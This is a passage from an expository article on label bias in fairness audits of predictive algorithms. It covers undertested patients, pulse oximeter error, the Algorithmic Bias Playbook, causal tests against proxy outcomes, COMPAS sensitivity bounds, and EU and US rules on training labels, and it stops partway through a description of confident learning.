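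Arrest labels can also change meaning over time. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America*, US drug arrest rates fell by about half between 2019 and 2024. If drug offending fell by less, arrest records now miss a larger share of it. A tool fitted to older arrests would then seem to overpredict, even if the people it scores behaved as before. This matters for PATTERN, the federal prison tool, because its 2024 review tracked rearrests among people released in fiscal year 2019, before much of this decline.

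### Patients whom nobody tested

A diagnosis requires a patient to see a doctor and the doctor to look for the disease. An algorithm that ranks emergency department patients for beds, for example, might check for a history of heart failure. Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024) point out in *Bias in medical AI* that the algorithm cannot distinguish a patient who never had heart failure from one whose diagnosis is in another hospital's files.

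Developers often turn missing tests into negative labels. Many models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, use definitions based on laboratory results, so an untested patient counts as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, write the label as follows:

recorded label = true condition, if a doctor tested the patient

recorded label = negative, if nobody did.

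If the test is accurate, no healthy patient has a positive label, and the missed-positive rate ρ+ is the share of ill patients who went untested.

The paper uses "disparate censorship" to mean any difference in testing rates between groups. Such a difference can be harmless, for example when doctors test one group less because it is healthier. "Undertesting" means that doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk. Even undertesting causes no label errors if all the untested patients are healthy.

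When undertesting misses ill patients, its effect on a model depends on how the patient groups differ. If the groups have the same characteristics and risks, no performance gap appears between them, because the model cannot treat them differently. The missed cases can still make the model perform worse for everyone.

Chang and colleagues simulated a high-risk group and a low-risk group, in which everyone with a risk score of at least 5 was ill. Simulated doctors tested everyone at or above a threshold, which could be raised for either group, plus a small random share of the people below it. The researchers trained models on the resulting labels and evaluated them against the true condition. Raising the high-risk group's threshold from 5 to 7 steadily widened the AUC gap between the groups. Raising the low-risk group's threshold over the same range left a gap of at most 0.01, because that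 group had fewer ill patients to miss.

In another simulation, the groups had the same characteristics but the disease presented differently in each, as heart attacks can in women and men. A testing rule that suits one group misses ill people in the other at many levels of risk. The performance gaps grew as the differences in presentation widened and as more patients went untested.

A hospital that evaluated such a model against its own records might not notice the problem. When doctors choose whom to test by apparent risk, the ill patients they miss are mostly those who seem to be at low risk. If the model also gives those patients low scores, its measured AUC can exceed its true AUC, as an earlier section showed. Doctors who trust the low scores would then order even fewer tests for these patients, and the next model would be trained on the resulting records.

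Chang and colleagues compared testing rates in 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients, using MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital. Black patients were significantly less likely to have several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures, chest X-rays and arterial blood gas tests. The comparison does not adjust for how ill the patients were, so it does not establish that Black patients were undertested.

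Heavy testing can also bias labels in the opposite direction. In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) note that affluent communities have inflated rates of thyroid and breast cancer diagnoses because their residents get more screening. A model trained to predict those diagnoses could lead to even more screening for people who already get plenty.

### Diagnosed diabetes and measured diabetes

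A survey that tests everyone avoids this problem. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) used data on about 18,000 adults from the 2011 to 2018 National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, in which the US government interviews people and takes physical measurements. The survey records whether a doctor has ever told each person that they have diabetes, and it also includes a blood test.

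The researchers trained two models to predict diabetes from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. One was trained on a combined label, which counted people as diabetic if they had either a positive blood test or a doctor's diagnosis, and the other on the diagnosis alone. The model trained on the combined label gave accurate average risks for each racial group. Measured against that label, the model trained on diagnoses underestimated risk for every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic people.

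Adding group membership to a model's inputs is a common fix for miscalibration, but the comparison shows its limits. With the combined label, a model without race underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients, and adding race fixed this. With diagnoses as the label, adding race helps the model predict who gets diagnosed, so its predictions also reflect any racial differences in access to doctors.

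Small errors matter here because Chohlas-Wood and colleagues recommend screening anyone whose risk is above 1.5%, which is a low threshold. Suppose that doctors have diagnosed 80% of the diabetes in one group and 60% in another. A person with a true risk of 2% would have a recorded risk of 1.6% in the first group and 1.2% in the second, and so would be screened only if they were in the first group. Diagnosis is also a particularly poor label for screening because it marks as healthy the people screening is supposed to find, those who have diabetes without knowing it.

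The combined label also has errors, because a single blood test can be wrong and counting people who meet either criterion includes the false positives of both. But everyone in the sample was eligible for the same blood test, so differences in how often people see a doctor can't explain the cases the test adds.

### When the outcome is missing

A developer could leave untested patients out instead of counting them as healthy. Their outcomes are then missing because of an earlier decision about whom to test, which is the selective-labels problem from the first section. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) describes disparate censorship as a variant of that problem in which untested people count as negative.

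Counting untested patients as healthy can distort the disease rate, and so can leaving them out. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and doctors test 300, including 80 of the ill ones. The true disease rate is 10%, but counting the untested as healthy gives 8% and leaving them out gives 27%. Data from the tested patients can still give the correct risk for each kind of patient if doctors choose whom to test using only information that the model also has. If doctors also respond to something outside the record, such as how unwell a patient looks, tested and untested patients with identical records may have different risks.

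For bail decisions, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, proposed a partial solution called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges release more people than others:

1. Find the most lenient judge, who might release 900 of 1,000 defendants. The outcomes of those 900 are known.
2. Rank the 900 by the model's risk score and treat the 100 riskiest as detained.
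3. Count the failures among the remaining 800, such as rearrests, and divide by 1,000.
4. Compare the result with the failure rate of a judge who released 800 of 1,000 similar defendants.

The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar cases, for example because the court assigns cases at random. Contraction also cannot evaluate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge did. If the outcome is rearrest, contraction deals with the missing labels but does not correct errors in the recorded ones.

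### Pulse oximeters

An instrument can be less accurate for some people than for others, even though its readings seem more objective than a police officer's or doctor's decision. A pulse oximeter, for example, estimates blood oxygen from light passed through a finger, and skin pigment can affect the estimate. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (Kulkarni and Visweswaran, 2026) lists the resulting racial bias among the measurement errors that medical AI can inherit.

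In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes. Among readings of 92% to 96%, which doctors usually find reassuring, they counted how often the blood test showed a saturation below 88%. At the University of Michigan's hospital, this happened for 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. In a larger set of patients from other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

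If a developer used the oximeter to label patients as having low oxygen or not, these hidden cases would be positives recorded as negatives. The percentages are contamination shares (β) for that band of readings, not missed-positive rates, because they are calculated among patients with reassuring readings. If the Michigan figures applied to all recorded negatives and the errors were random, a model with a true AUC of 0.80 in both groups would have a measured AUC of about 0.76 for Black patients and 0.79 for white patients.

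The arterial blood gas test is much more accurate than the oximeter, but doctors decide who gets one. In the MIMIC-IV data, Black patients were less likely to be tested. If doctors tested Black patients only when they looked especially ill, the comparison would exaggerate the racial difference in hidden low oxygen. The study also used race as a stand-in for skin colour, so it could not measure how the oximeter's error changes from lighter to darker skin.

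The US Food and Drug Administration warned in February 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect pulse oximeter readings. In January 2025 it proposed in draft guidance that manufacturers test oximeters on more people and a wider range of skin tones. Better devices would not correct the readings already in hospital databases, which developers still use for training. Kulkarni and Visweswaran warn that models trained on such data may amplify the devices' errors instead of detecting them.

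### Knee X-rays and reported pain

Expert grading scales can miss disease in a similar way. Radiologists commonly grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, using X-ray features such as joint narrowing. Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from causes outside the knee, or from damage inside it that the scale doesn't measure.

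Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, tested the second possibility by changing the label. They trained a neural network on knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported instead of the radiologist's severity grade. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and white patients, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%.

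A model trained to reproduce the grades could have agreed with radiologists almost perfectly and still missed whatever the new network found. The choice of label matters to patients because doctors consider how severe the damage is when deciding who should have a knee replacement.

Reported pain is also an imperfect label. People may use a pain scale differently, and stress or illness elsewhere in the body can make a knee hurt more. These influences leave no obvious mark on the joint, so a network given only X-rays should have trouble learning them, unless it can infer a patient's background from the image. The remaining 57% of the difference could reflect damage that X-rays don't show, pain from other causes or differences in how people report pain. Comparing X-rays with pain scores cannot show how much each contributes.

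## Fairness audits that have a better outcome to check against

To find label bias, an auditor needs a reference outcome, a second measurement that is closer to the intended target than the recorded label. The study of the health-cost algorithm had several, because the hospital kept diagnoses and blood tests as well as bills. Two of the study's researchers and four colleagues later turned its method into a manual for health organisations and regulators, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan et al., 2021).

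### The Playbook's procedure

The audit begins with a list of every algorithm in use. The Playbook defines an algorithm as any number that staff use to inform a decision, so the list includes simple points scores as well as machine learning models. Because organisations often have no central record of their algorithms, the auditor interviews people across departments and searches databases for column names containing words such as "score", "risk" or "predict". A senior manager is responsible for keeping the list current.

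For each algorithm, the auditor then writes down the intended target, which the Playbook calls the "ideal target", and the label the algorithm actually predicts. The intended target is what the person making the decision would most want to know. The label can be hard to find. In the Playbook's running example, the head of a care programme knows only that the tool predicts "risk", and the auditor learns from the developer's promotional material that it predicts cost.

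With the two side by side, a mismatch is easier to see. These are some of the Playbook's examples:

| Algorithm | Intended target | Label | Source of possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | A condition needing immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient will probably use | Equally ill patients use different amounts, depending on race and insurance |
| Appointment "no-show" prediction | Choosing not to attend | Any missed appointment | Some patients face more barriers to attending |
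| Prediction of new disease | The start of the disease | A billing code for the disease | Coding varies with the doctor, hospital and insurer |
| Mobility score used at discharge | Ability to live at home without help | Physical movement and daily activities | The same limitation has a larger effect on people with low incomes |

The auditor picks a high-risk algorithm from the list and chooses which groups to compare. If the records don't include race, the Playbook suggests estimating it from surnames and addresses. But Bakalar and colleagues warn that inferring such characteristics is likely to multiply mistakes in assigning people to groups.

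The main test is to plot the average reference outcome against score percentile, with a separate line for each group. If the lines separate, people with the same score have different needs, on average, depending on their group. This is the usual test of calibration across groups, with the reference outcome in place of the label. If the chart is hard to read, the auditor can run a statistical test on the people above the decision threshold.

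Every reference outcome in health data has its own flaws, so the Playbook advises repeating the chart for as many outcomes as possible.

In emergency triage, sensitivity matters most, because an unnecessary quick assessment does little harm while a missed critical condition can be fatal. For one medical centre, emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss, and a team translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes in the records. The Playbook reports that, against this reference, the existing triage tool detected critical conditions much better in white patients than in Black patients, but gives no figures.

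Once an auditor has found bias, the first remedy to try is retraining the model on the reference outcome, as the health-cost researchers did with chronic conditions. This requires enough cases with a recorded reference outcome. One organisation wanted to find people with high blood sugar but had test results for only some of its patients. A model trained on everyone would have treated untested people as healthy. The organisation trained a model on tested patients, used it to score the untested ones, and planned to send home-testing kits to those with the highest predicted risk. Early results suggested that this high-risk group was disproportionately made up of patients of colour and people in poorer areas.

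Only patients with high scores receive kits, so the results can't check the model's low predictions. If tested patients differ from untested ones in ways the records don't capture, the model could give low scores to untested people who are ill. Sending kits to some randomly chosen low-scoring patients would show how often this happens.

If neither a new label nor new data fixes the problem, the Playbook recommends suspending or withdrawing the algorithm. It also recommends regular audits and a permanent record of each model's performance, by group, on both the label and the intended target.

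Obermeyer and colleagues write that in their work with dozens of organisations, badly chosen labels caused bias far more often than unrepresentative training data did. They give no counts, and organisations that seek help with biased algorithms may not be typical.

### Why the model's own label cannot reveal the fault

An audit usually starts with what the Playbook calls basic checks. The auditor compares the training population with the people the model now scores, and tests whether the model predicts its label equally well for each group. These checks can show that a model has learned its label badly, but not that the label is a poor choice.

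The calibration test only compares predictions with the recorded label, so a good enough model passes whatever the label measures. If a model correctly predicts the average label for people with the same features and group, then people with the same score have the same average label in every group. If the hospital had trained an equally good model to predict the number of letters in each patient's street name instead of cost, that model would have passed too.

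A second outcome can provide the missing information, but only if its own errors don't produce the same pattern.

### When a second proxy can expose bias in the first

In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) worked out when a test against a proxy gives the right answer about the intended target. Their causal diagrams contain a person's group, the features available to the model, the unobserved target Y\* and one or more proxies.

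In the simplest diagram, an arrow runs from the features to the target and another from the target to the proxy, as when illness leads to a diagnosis. The proxy is biased if group is also linked to it by a route that bypasses the target. Access to doctors could create such a link, because it affects who gets a diagnosis and differs between groups. Without that link, the proxy is independent of group given the target:

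proxy ⊥ group | Y\*.

A proxy is unbiased in this sense if people in the same true state have the same chance of a positive proxy, whichever group they belong to. For yes-or-no outcomes, this means that ρ+ and ρ− are the same in every group. An unbiased proxy can still be wrong very often.

Some proxies instead cause the target, as high blood pressure can cause stroke. The condition is then that people with the same proxy value must have the same chance of the target outcome in every group. For yes-or-no outcomes, this means the contamination shares α and β must each be equal across groups.

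Some of the diagrams also link group to the target by a path outside the features, so people with identical features have different risks in different groups. A model then generally needs group as an input to be calibrated. The difference in risk is real and does not make the proxy biased.

None of the diagrams has an arrow that runs from the features straight to a proxy that is a consequence of the target. The proxy's errors are therefore random within each true class, and the earlier equation for recorded risk applies. Among people with the same score, let the gap be the difference between two groups' outcome rates. If the proxy is unbiased,

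gap on the proxy = (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) × gap on the target.

A gap on the proxy therefore proves a gap on the target. Mhasawade and colleagues prove this in general, and say that the reverse requires further assumptions, which they leave to later work. For yes-or-no outcomes in these diagrams, the equation shows that the reverse holds unless ρ+ and ρ− add up to exactly 1, which would make the proxy useless. But a noisy proxy can make a real gap look too small to detect in a sample of ordinary size.

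A model that is calibrated across groups on a biased proxy will generally be miscalibrated on the target, so passing a calibration test against the proxy is usually a bad sign. A model that fails the test can also be miscalibrated on the target.

#### Simulated data

The researchers checked these results by simulating 10,000 people at a time, half for training and half for testing. They trained a separate model to predict the target and each proxy, always with group membership as an input.

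One simulation had three proxies, all consequences of the target. Two were unbiased, one of them much noisier than the other. The third was biased, and was positive for about 90% of true negatives in one group and 50% in the other. The model trained on the biased proxy was calibrated across groups when tested against that proxy, but not against the target or either unbiased proxy. The model trained on the target was calibrated across groups when tested against both unbiased proxies, but not against the biased one.

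The gap was smaller on the noisier proxy, as the equation predicts. Under the formulas used to generate the data, a true gap of 20 points would appear as roughly four points on the better proxy and one point on the noisier one.

In another simulation, both available proxies were biased. The model trained on the target failed the audit against each proxy, so an auditor with only those two proxies would have rejected the correct model.

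#### Health data

Mhasawade and colleagues then used the health-cost study's synthetic records, which cover 48,784 patient-years. They treated cost as the biased proxy and the number of chronic conditions as the unbiased one. They trained a model to predict cost without using race. At the 55th percentile of its scores, where the hospital's system began asking doctors to consider a patient, white patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions.

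A developer who saw only the cost gap might try to correct it by adding race to the model. When the researchers did this, the two groups' costs became equal at the same percentile, but the gap in chronic conditions widened. The model had learned that Black patients cost less than white patients with the same features, so it lowered their scores even though they were sicker.

Whether adding race makes a model fairer therefore depends on the label, as it did in the diabetes survey.

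#### Choosing the reference

This method requires at least one unbiased proxy, and the data alone cannot show which proxy that is. Mhasawade and colleagues say that choosing one takes knowledge of how the records arose, and that they do not know how to identify a biased proxy without that knowledge. If a model is calibrated across groups on one proxy and clearly miscalibrated on another, the two proxies cannot both be unbiased under these diagrams. If the results agree, both proxies may be unbiased or both may have the same bias. Arrests and convictions, for example, could agree closely because a conviction usually starts with an arrest.

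An imperfect reference can still support a finding if its likely bias would tend to hide that finding, as with the diagnosis codes in the health-cost study. The opposite finding, that the algorithm favoured Black patients, would have been much less convincing because missing diagnoses could have produced it.

### Testing the people who make the labels

When people make the labels, an auditor can test their judgement directly. Bakalar and colleagues describe how a team at Facebook did this, using the example of reviewers who decide whether posts break a bullying policy. An expert in the policy judges a subset of the same posts, and the team treats the expert's answers as the truth.

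The team wanted to know whether reviewers apply the same standard to borderline posts by different groups. Comparing the reviewers' error rates for each group would not show this, because most posts are easy to judge and these easy posts affect the rates. If one group posts many birthday greetings, which no reviewer would mistake for bullying, its false positive rate falls even though the reviewers are no more careful with its borderline posts.

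They used signal detection theory, a model of decision-making that psychologists have applied to radar operators and doctors. It assumes that a reviewer forms an overall impression of each post, the signal, and reports the post if the signal exceeds a threshold *t*. Signals from harmless posts follow a bell curve centred on zero. Signals from bullying posts follow a curve of the same width centred on *d*′, which is larger when the two kinds are easier to tell apart. If φ is the share of posts that are bullying according to the expert, the calculation for each group is:

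1. *t* = Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate), where Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the standard bell curve into a position on it.
2. *d*′ = *t* − Φ⁻¹(false negative rate).
3. *c* = [(1 − φ) / φ] × e^(*d*′²/2 − *t* × *d*′).
4. Implied threshold = 1 / (1 + *c*).

The implied threshold is the chance that a post exactly on the reviewers' borderline is bullying. The number *c* is how many times worse missing a bullying post must be than removing a harmless one for that threshold to make sense.

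Suppose that reviewers wrongly report 5% of harmless posts and miss 20% of bullying posts in two groups. In both, *t* is 1.64 and *d*′ is 2.49. The groups differ only in how common bullying is:

| Share of posts that are bullying | *c* | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 5% | 7.0 | 13% |

Reviewers report a borderline post from the group with less bullying when it has only a one-in-eight chance of breaking the policy, but require a two-in-five chance for the other group. Unless Facebook had decided that mistakes matter more for one group, this would be a double standard. The reviewers would still pass an audit for equal error rates.

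The result depends on the assumption that the bell curves fit. Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives wrong thresholds if posts fall into three clusters: obviously harmless, obviously bullying and ambiguous. This is a serious limitation because a large number of obviously harmless posts was one reason for not comparing error rates. A low *d*′ is also hard to interpret, because the posts may be hard to judge or reviewers may be rushing through posts by people they care less about.

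The test also depends on the expert being correct. An expert who shares the reviewers' prejudice will agree with their mistakes, and one who faithfully applies an unfair policy won't reveal that it is unfair. Bakalar and colleagues treat the fairness of the policy as a separate question. They describe the method but don't publish results for Facebook's own reviewers, so readers can't tell how much bias it found.

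### Rechecking a sample of labels

An auditor who can't afford better labels for everyone can buy them for a random sample. Suppose a hospital's heart failure model has a measured AUC of 0.80 among both rural and urban patients. Cardiologists re-examine 500 patients in each group whose records show no heart failure. They find it in 40 of the rural patients (8%) and 10 of the urban patients (2%).

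The difference is six percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 500 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 500) = 0.0137,

which gives a 95% interval of about 3.3 to 8.7 points. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation, and the records do miss more disease among rural patients with no diagnosis.

These percentages are the contamination shares β. If no recorded positives are wrong, α is zero, and the earlier correction for random errors gives

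rural AUC = 0.5 + 0.30 / 0.92 = 0.826

urban AUC = 0.5 + 0.30 / 0.98 = 0.806.

The apparent tie becomes a two-point lead for rural patients, but that lead is uncertain. If each group's test set had 300 recorded positives and 2,000 recorded negatives, sampling error alone would give each measured AUC a margin of about ±0.03.

The effect on calibration is much larger. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 patients in each group have a recorded diagnosis. The other 800 then include about 64 undiagnosed cases in the rural group and 16 in the urban group, so 24% of rural cases and 7% of urban ones are missing from the records. If errors are random within each class, a recorded risk of 30% corresponds to a true risk of 40% for rural patients and 32% for urban patients, a difference that a hospital would miss if it compared only the AUCs.

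The rechecked sample has to be random, because reviewing only the cases where the model disagrees with the record can only raise the model's measured performance. The cardiologists should not see the model's score or the recorded diagnosis. The sample should include some recorded positives, to keep the cardiologists from guessing the recorded diagnosis and to estimate α. The cardiologists' own errors matter most where hidden cases are rare. If they wrongly diagnosed 2% of healthy people, those errors would account for the entire urban figure.

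#### Checking whether errors vary with the score

The correction assumes that undiagnosed patients have the same spread of scores as diagnosed ones. The auditor can check this by dividing patients into score bands. The table uses the rural group, with 200 recorded positives and 500 rechecked negatives, and shows two ways in which the 40 hidden cases could be distributed:

| Score | Recorded positives | Negatives rechecked | Hidden cases if errors are random | Hidden cases if mostly low-scoring |
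|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 300 | 6 | 22 |
| Middle | 60 | 150 | 12 | 12 |
| High | 112 | 50 | 22 | 6 |

When errors are random, the share of hidden cases among the rechecked negatives climbs from 2% to 44% across the score bands, because patients with high scores are more likely to be ill. When hidden cases are mostly low-scoring, the share stays almost flat, going from 7% to 12%. A constant share across bands is therefore not evidence that errors are random.

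The missed-positive rate should be constant across score bands. Because the cardiologists rechecked 500 of 800 recorded negatives, each hidden case they found stands for 1.6 patients. If the errors are random, the low band has an estimated 9.6 hidden cases and 28 recorded ones, so its missed-positive rate is 26%. The rate is 24% in both the middle and high bands. If the hidden cases are mostly low-scoring, the rates are 56% in the low band, 24% in the middle and 8% in the high, and the auditor should reject the correction.

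Using the formula anyway would move the AUC estimate in the wrong direction if the hidden cases are mostly low-scoring. Ranking patients by these bands gives a measured AUC of 0.80, and the formula raises it to about 0.83 whether the hidden cases are mostly low-scoring or the errors are random. Counting the hidden cases as positive, with the same weight of 1.6, gives a true AUC of 0.82 if errors are random but 0.74 if hidden cases are mostly low-scoring.

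An auditor who has each patient's score can skip the formula and use this weighted count, which doesn't assume that errors are random. The formula is useful mainly for correcting a published AUC when the individual scores are unavailable. The cardiologists found only ten hidden cases in the urban group, so neither method would be precise there, and the check by score band would detect only an extreme pattern.

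### What the law requires of labels

The European Union's AI Act has rules that affect the labels in "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Under the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers must manage the labelling of training, validation and test data properly, examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The data must also be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors" in view of the system's purpose. This requirement covers the labels, according to a recital (an explanatory passage that guides interpretation) in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

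The duty to set out assumptions comes closest to the Playbook's comparison of target and label. A developer who predicts cost to find sick patients would have to write down the assumption that cost tracks illness. The reference to purpose could also matter, since a perfectly accurate record of spending can still be a poor measure of illness. But Article 10 doesn't specifically require a test against a reference outcome, and a provider might try to comply by checking only that the records are accurate.

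The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It also lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. According to the regulation's recitals, this permission should apply before the high-risk duties do, so that providers can prepare.

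US health rules address discrimination and disclosure more than label quality. A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health organisations that receive federal funds from discriminating through tools that support patient care decisions. These organisations must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The health-cost algorithm did not use race, so a hospital could meet the duty to identify such tools without examining it, but the general ban would still apply.

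The duty to identify tools took effect in May 2025. The American College of Radiology noted at the time that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS)'s plans for enforcing it had become less clear. A federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions that October, but the other provisions remain in force, according to HHS (2026).

Another US rule is about to end. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, including its intended use, its training data and how well it performs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the government adopted a rule in October 2026 that ends this requirement. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) states that most of the new rule takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication.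 Hospitals will then depend on developers to volunteer what a model learned to predict.

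## Fairness audits with no better outcome to check against

Suppose that a file records a positive outcome for 20% of one group and 30% of another, and that the auditor has nothing to check it against. The groups may really differ. But if the records miss more of the first group's positives, the groups could have the same true rate, or the first group could have the higher one:

| Explanation | True rates | Share of positives missing from the records |
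|---|---|---|
| The records are complete | 20% and 30% | 0% and 0% |
| The groups are alike | 40% and 40% | 50% and 25% |
| The first group has more positives | 50% and 40% | 60% and 25% |

All three explanations produce the same file, and neither more records nor more detail about each person would favour any row over the others.

An auditor can still ask how many hidden positives it would take to overturn a finding. Several other methods try to identify the wrong labels, but each needs an assumption in place of the missing outcome.

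### How much label error would overturn a finding

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, applied a sensitivity analysis to COMPAS, the court risk score at the centre of the ProPublica dispute. They varied the assumed number of hidden reoffenders and recalculated each fairness measure. Let *h* be the share of the whole group who are positive but have no positive record, which equals the true rate multiplied by ρ+. In the second row of the table, *h* is 20% for the first group and 10% for the second.

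To simplify the algebra, the researchers assume that nobody has a false positive record and that Black defendants' records are complete, so all hidden reoffenders are white. They call both assumptions implausible in practice. They suggest reading *h* as the extra hidden reoffending among white defendants compared with Black defendants, and they show in a supplement how to drop the second assumption. They assume nothing about which white defendants are the hidden reoffenders.

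#### Bounds on AUC

Rank everyone by score, starting with 1 for the lowest. Let *n*₁ be the number of recorded positives, *n*₀ the number of recorded negatives, and *R* the sum of the positives' ranks. Each positive's rank counts that person and everyone with a lower score. Subtracting *n*₁(*n*₁ + 1)/2 removes the positives from this count and leaves the number of pairs in which a positive outscores a negative. So, if there are no ties,

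AUC = [*R* − *n*₁(*n*₁ + 1)/2] / (*n*₁ × *n*₀).

If *k* of the recorded negatives are truly positive, and their ranks add up to *Q*, then

true AUC = [*R* + *Q* − (*n*₁ + *k*)(*n*₁ + *k* + 1)/2] / [(*n*₁ + *k*)(*n*₀ − *k*)].

Once *k* is fixed, only *Q* can vary, so the true AUC is lowest if the hidden positives are the *k* recorded negatives with the lowest scores, and highest if they are the *k* with the highest scores.

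Among the ten people in the first section, the four who were rearrested have ranks 10, 9, 7 and 4. These ranks sum to *R* = 30, so the measured AUC is (30 − 10)/24 = 0.83. If two others reoffended without being rearrested, the true AUC is (30 + *Q* − 21)/24, where *Q* is the sum of their ranks. The true AUC is 0.50 if those two are I and J, who have the lowest scores, and 0.96 if they are C and E.

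For white defendants scored by COMPAS, the measured AUC is about 0.69. The outer columns below give the bounds that Fogliato and colleagues calculated. The middle column applies the constant-rate formula, using the 39% of white defendants who have a recorded new offence in ProPublica's data:

| *h* | Hidden reoffenders score lowest | Errors random within the class | Hidden reoffenders score highest |
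|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The makers of COMPAS answered ProPublica partly by pointing out that the AUC was about the same for Black and white defendants. If only 5% of white defendants reoffended without being caught, the true AUCs could differ by six or seven points in either direction. If 12% did, the score might rank white defendants hardly better than chance.

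Fogliato and colleagues think the extremes are unlikely, because the hidden reoffenders were spread across the scores in their simulations, where the chance of getting caught rose or fell smoothly with risk. But the data cannot rule out the extremes. A tool trained on records that miss certain kinds of people will tend to give those people low scores, and the true AUC will then be closer to the lower bound.

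#### Error rates

COMPAS flagged 23% of the white defendants with no recorded new offence and missed 48% of those with one. White defendants had a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate than Black defendants, which was ProPublica's complaint. A common reply is that the error rates differ only because the groups reoffend at different rates. Setting *h* to 0.12 tests this reply by giving white defendants the same reoffending rate as Black defendants.

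The gaps don't disappear. White defendants' true false positive rate would be between 4% and 29%, and their true false negative rate between 37% and 60%. Neither range reaches the rate for Black defendants. How each gap changes depends on how many of the hidden reoffenders COMPAS flagged:

| Share of hidden reoffenders flagged | True gap in false positive rates | True gap in false negative rates |
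|---|---|---|
| Under 23% | narrower than measured | wider than measured |
| 23% to 52% | wider | wider |
| Over 52% | wider | narrower |

At least one gap is wider than it appears in the records, no matter who the hidden reoffenders are. The gap in false negative rates narrows only if COMPAS flagged hidden reoffenders more often than recorded ones, which the researchers consider unlikely. This conclusion is unusually strong for an audit with no better outcome to check against, but it depends on the two simplifying assumptions.

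#### Calibration

Defenders of COMPAS also relied on calibration. At each of its ten score levels, Black and white defendants have similar recorded reoffending rates, and the difference is not significant in a chi-squared test (p = 0.49). Fogliato and colleagues found that as few as 20 hidden white reoffenders, fewer than 1% of the white defendants, would make the difference significant if all of them were at level 8, where the recorded rates already differed most. When they limited hidden reoffenders to about a tenth of the reoffenders at any level, the minimum rose to 30.

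These are the most damaging placements. Failing the test shows that a difference is too large to be chance, but the difference may still be small. A test for a single shift across all the score levels is harder to make fail. It could fail at an *h* of 0.04, depending on the hidden reoffenders' scores, and would fail at about 0.07 whatever their scores.

Counting hidden reoffenders can also make an apparently biased tool look fair. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk model from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it overpredicted rearrest for white offenders. It would pass the chi-squared test if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders were hidden reoffenders with suitable scores. The records would then have missed only 6.9% of white reoffenders. If police arrest white offenders slightly less readily, correcting the model for the apparent bias could make it worse at predicting reoffending.

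#### Choosing the assumptions

The analysis is most useful when outside evidence, such as the surveys that compare arrests with admitted offences, limits *h*. Estimating *h* from the dataset itself is much less reliable. Fogliato and colleagues tried two standard estimators of ρ+ on the COMPAS data, with four types of model. One estimator put white defendants' missed-positive rate at 12% to 18%, and the other put it at about 55%. Both estimators assume that some people are certain to reoffend, and the researchers trusted neither result.

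*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) turned the approach into a general program. The auditor draws a causal diagram of how the errors arise and sets a maximum share of wrong labels. The program then searches for the smallest and largest values of a fairness measure that fit these assumptions and the data. It reproduced the COMPAS bounds for error rates and predictive parity.

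Stronger assumptions narrow the bounds sharply. When Fawkes and colleagues assumed that label errors were random within each true class and group, the bounds on the true false negative rate shrank to just the measured value. They warn that such an assumption gives a false sense of security if it is unrealistic, and they advise auditors to start with as few assumptions as possible and add others one at a time.

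They also tested models on 14 common fairness datasets. Demographic parity was the least sensitive to faults in the data, and predictive parity was the most sensitive. One model was trained on the Adult income data to have equal error rates across groups. If up to 5% of the labels were wrong and up to 5% of people were missing from the data, the audit result was compatible with the largest possible gap between groups. This is a worst case, but it means the audit alone could not rule out any degree of unfairness.

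### Flagging labels that conflict with predictions

Bounds show how much damage hidden errors could do, but not which labels are wrong. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a way to pick out suspects, which the audit of ImageNet and nine other test sets later used to decide what to send to reviewers. It works with any model that outputs probabilities:

1. Split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model predicts a case it has learned from.
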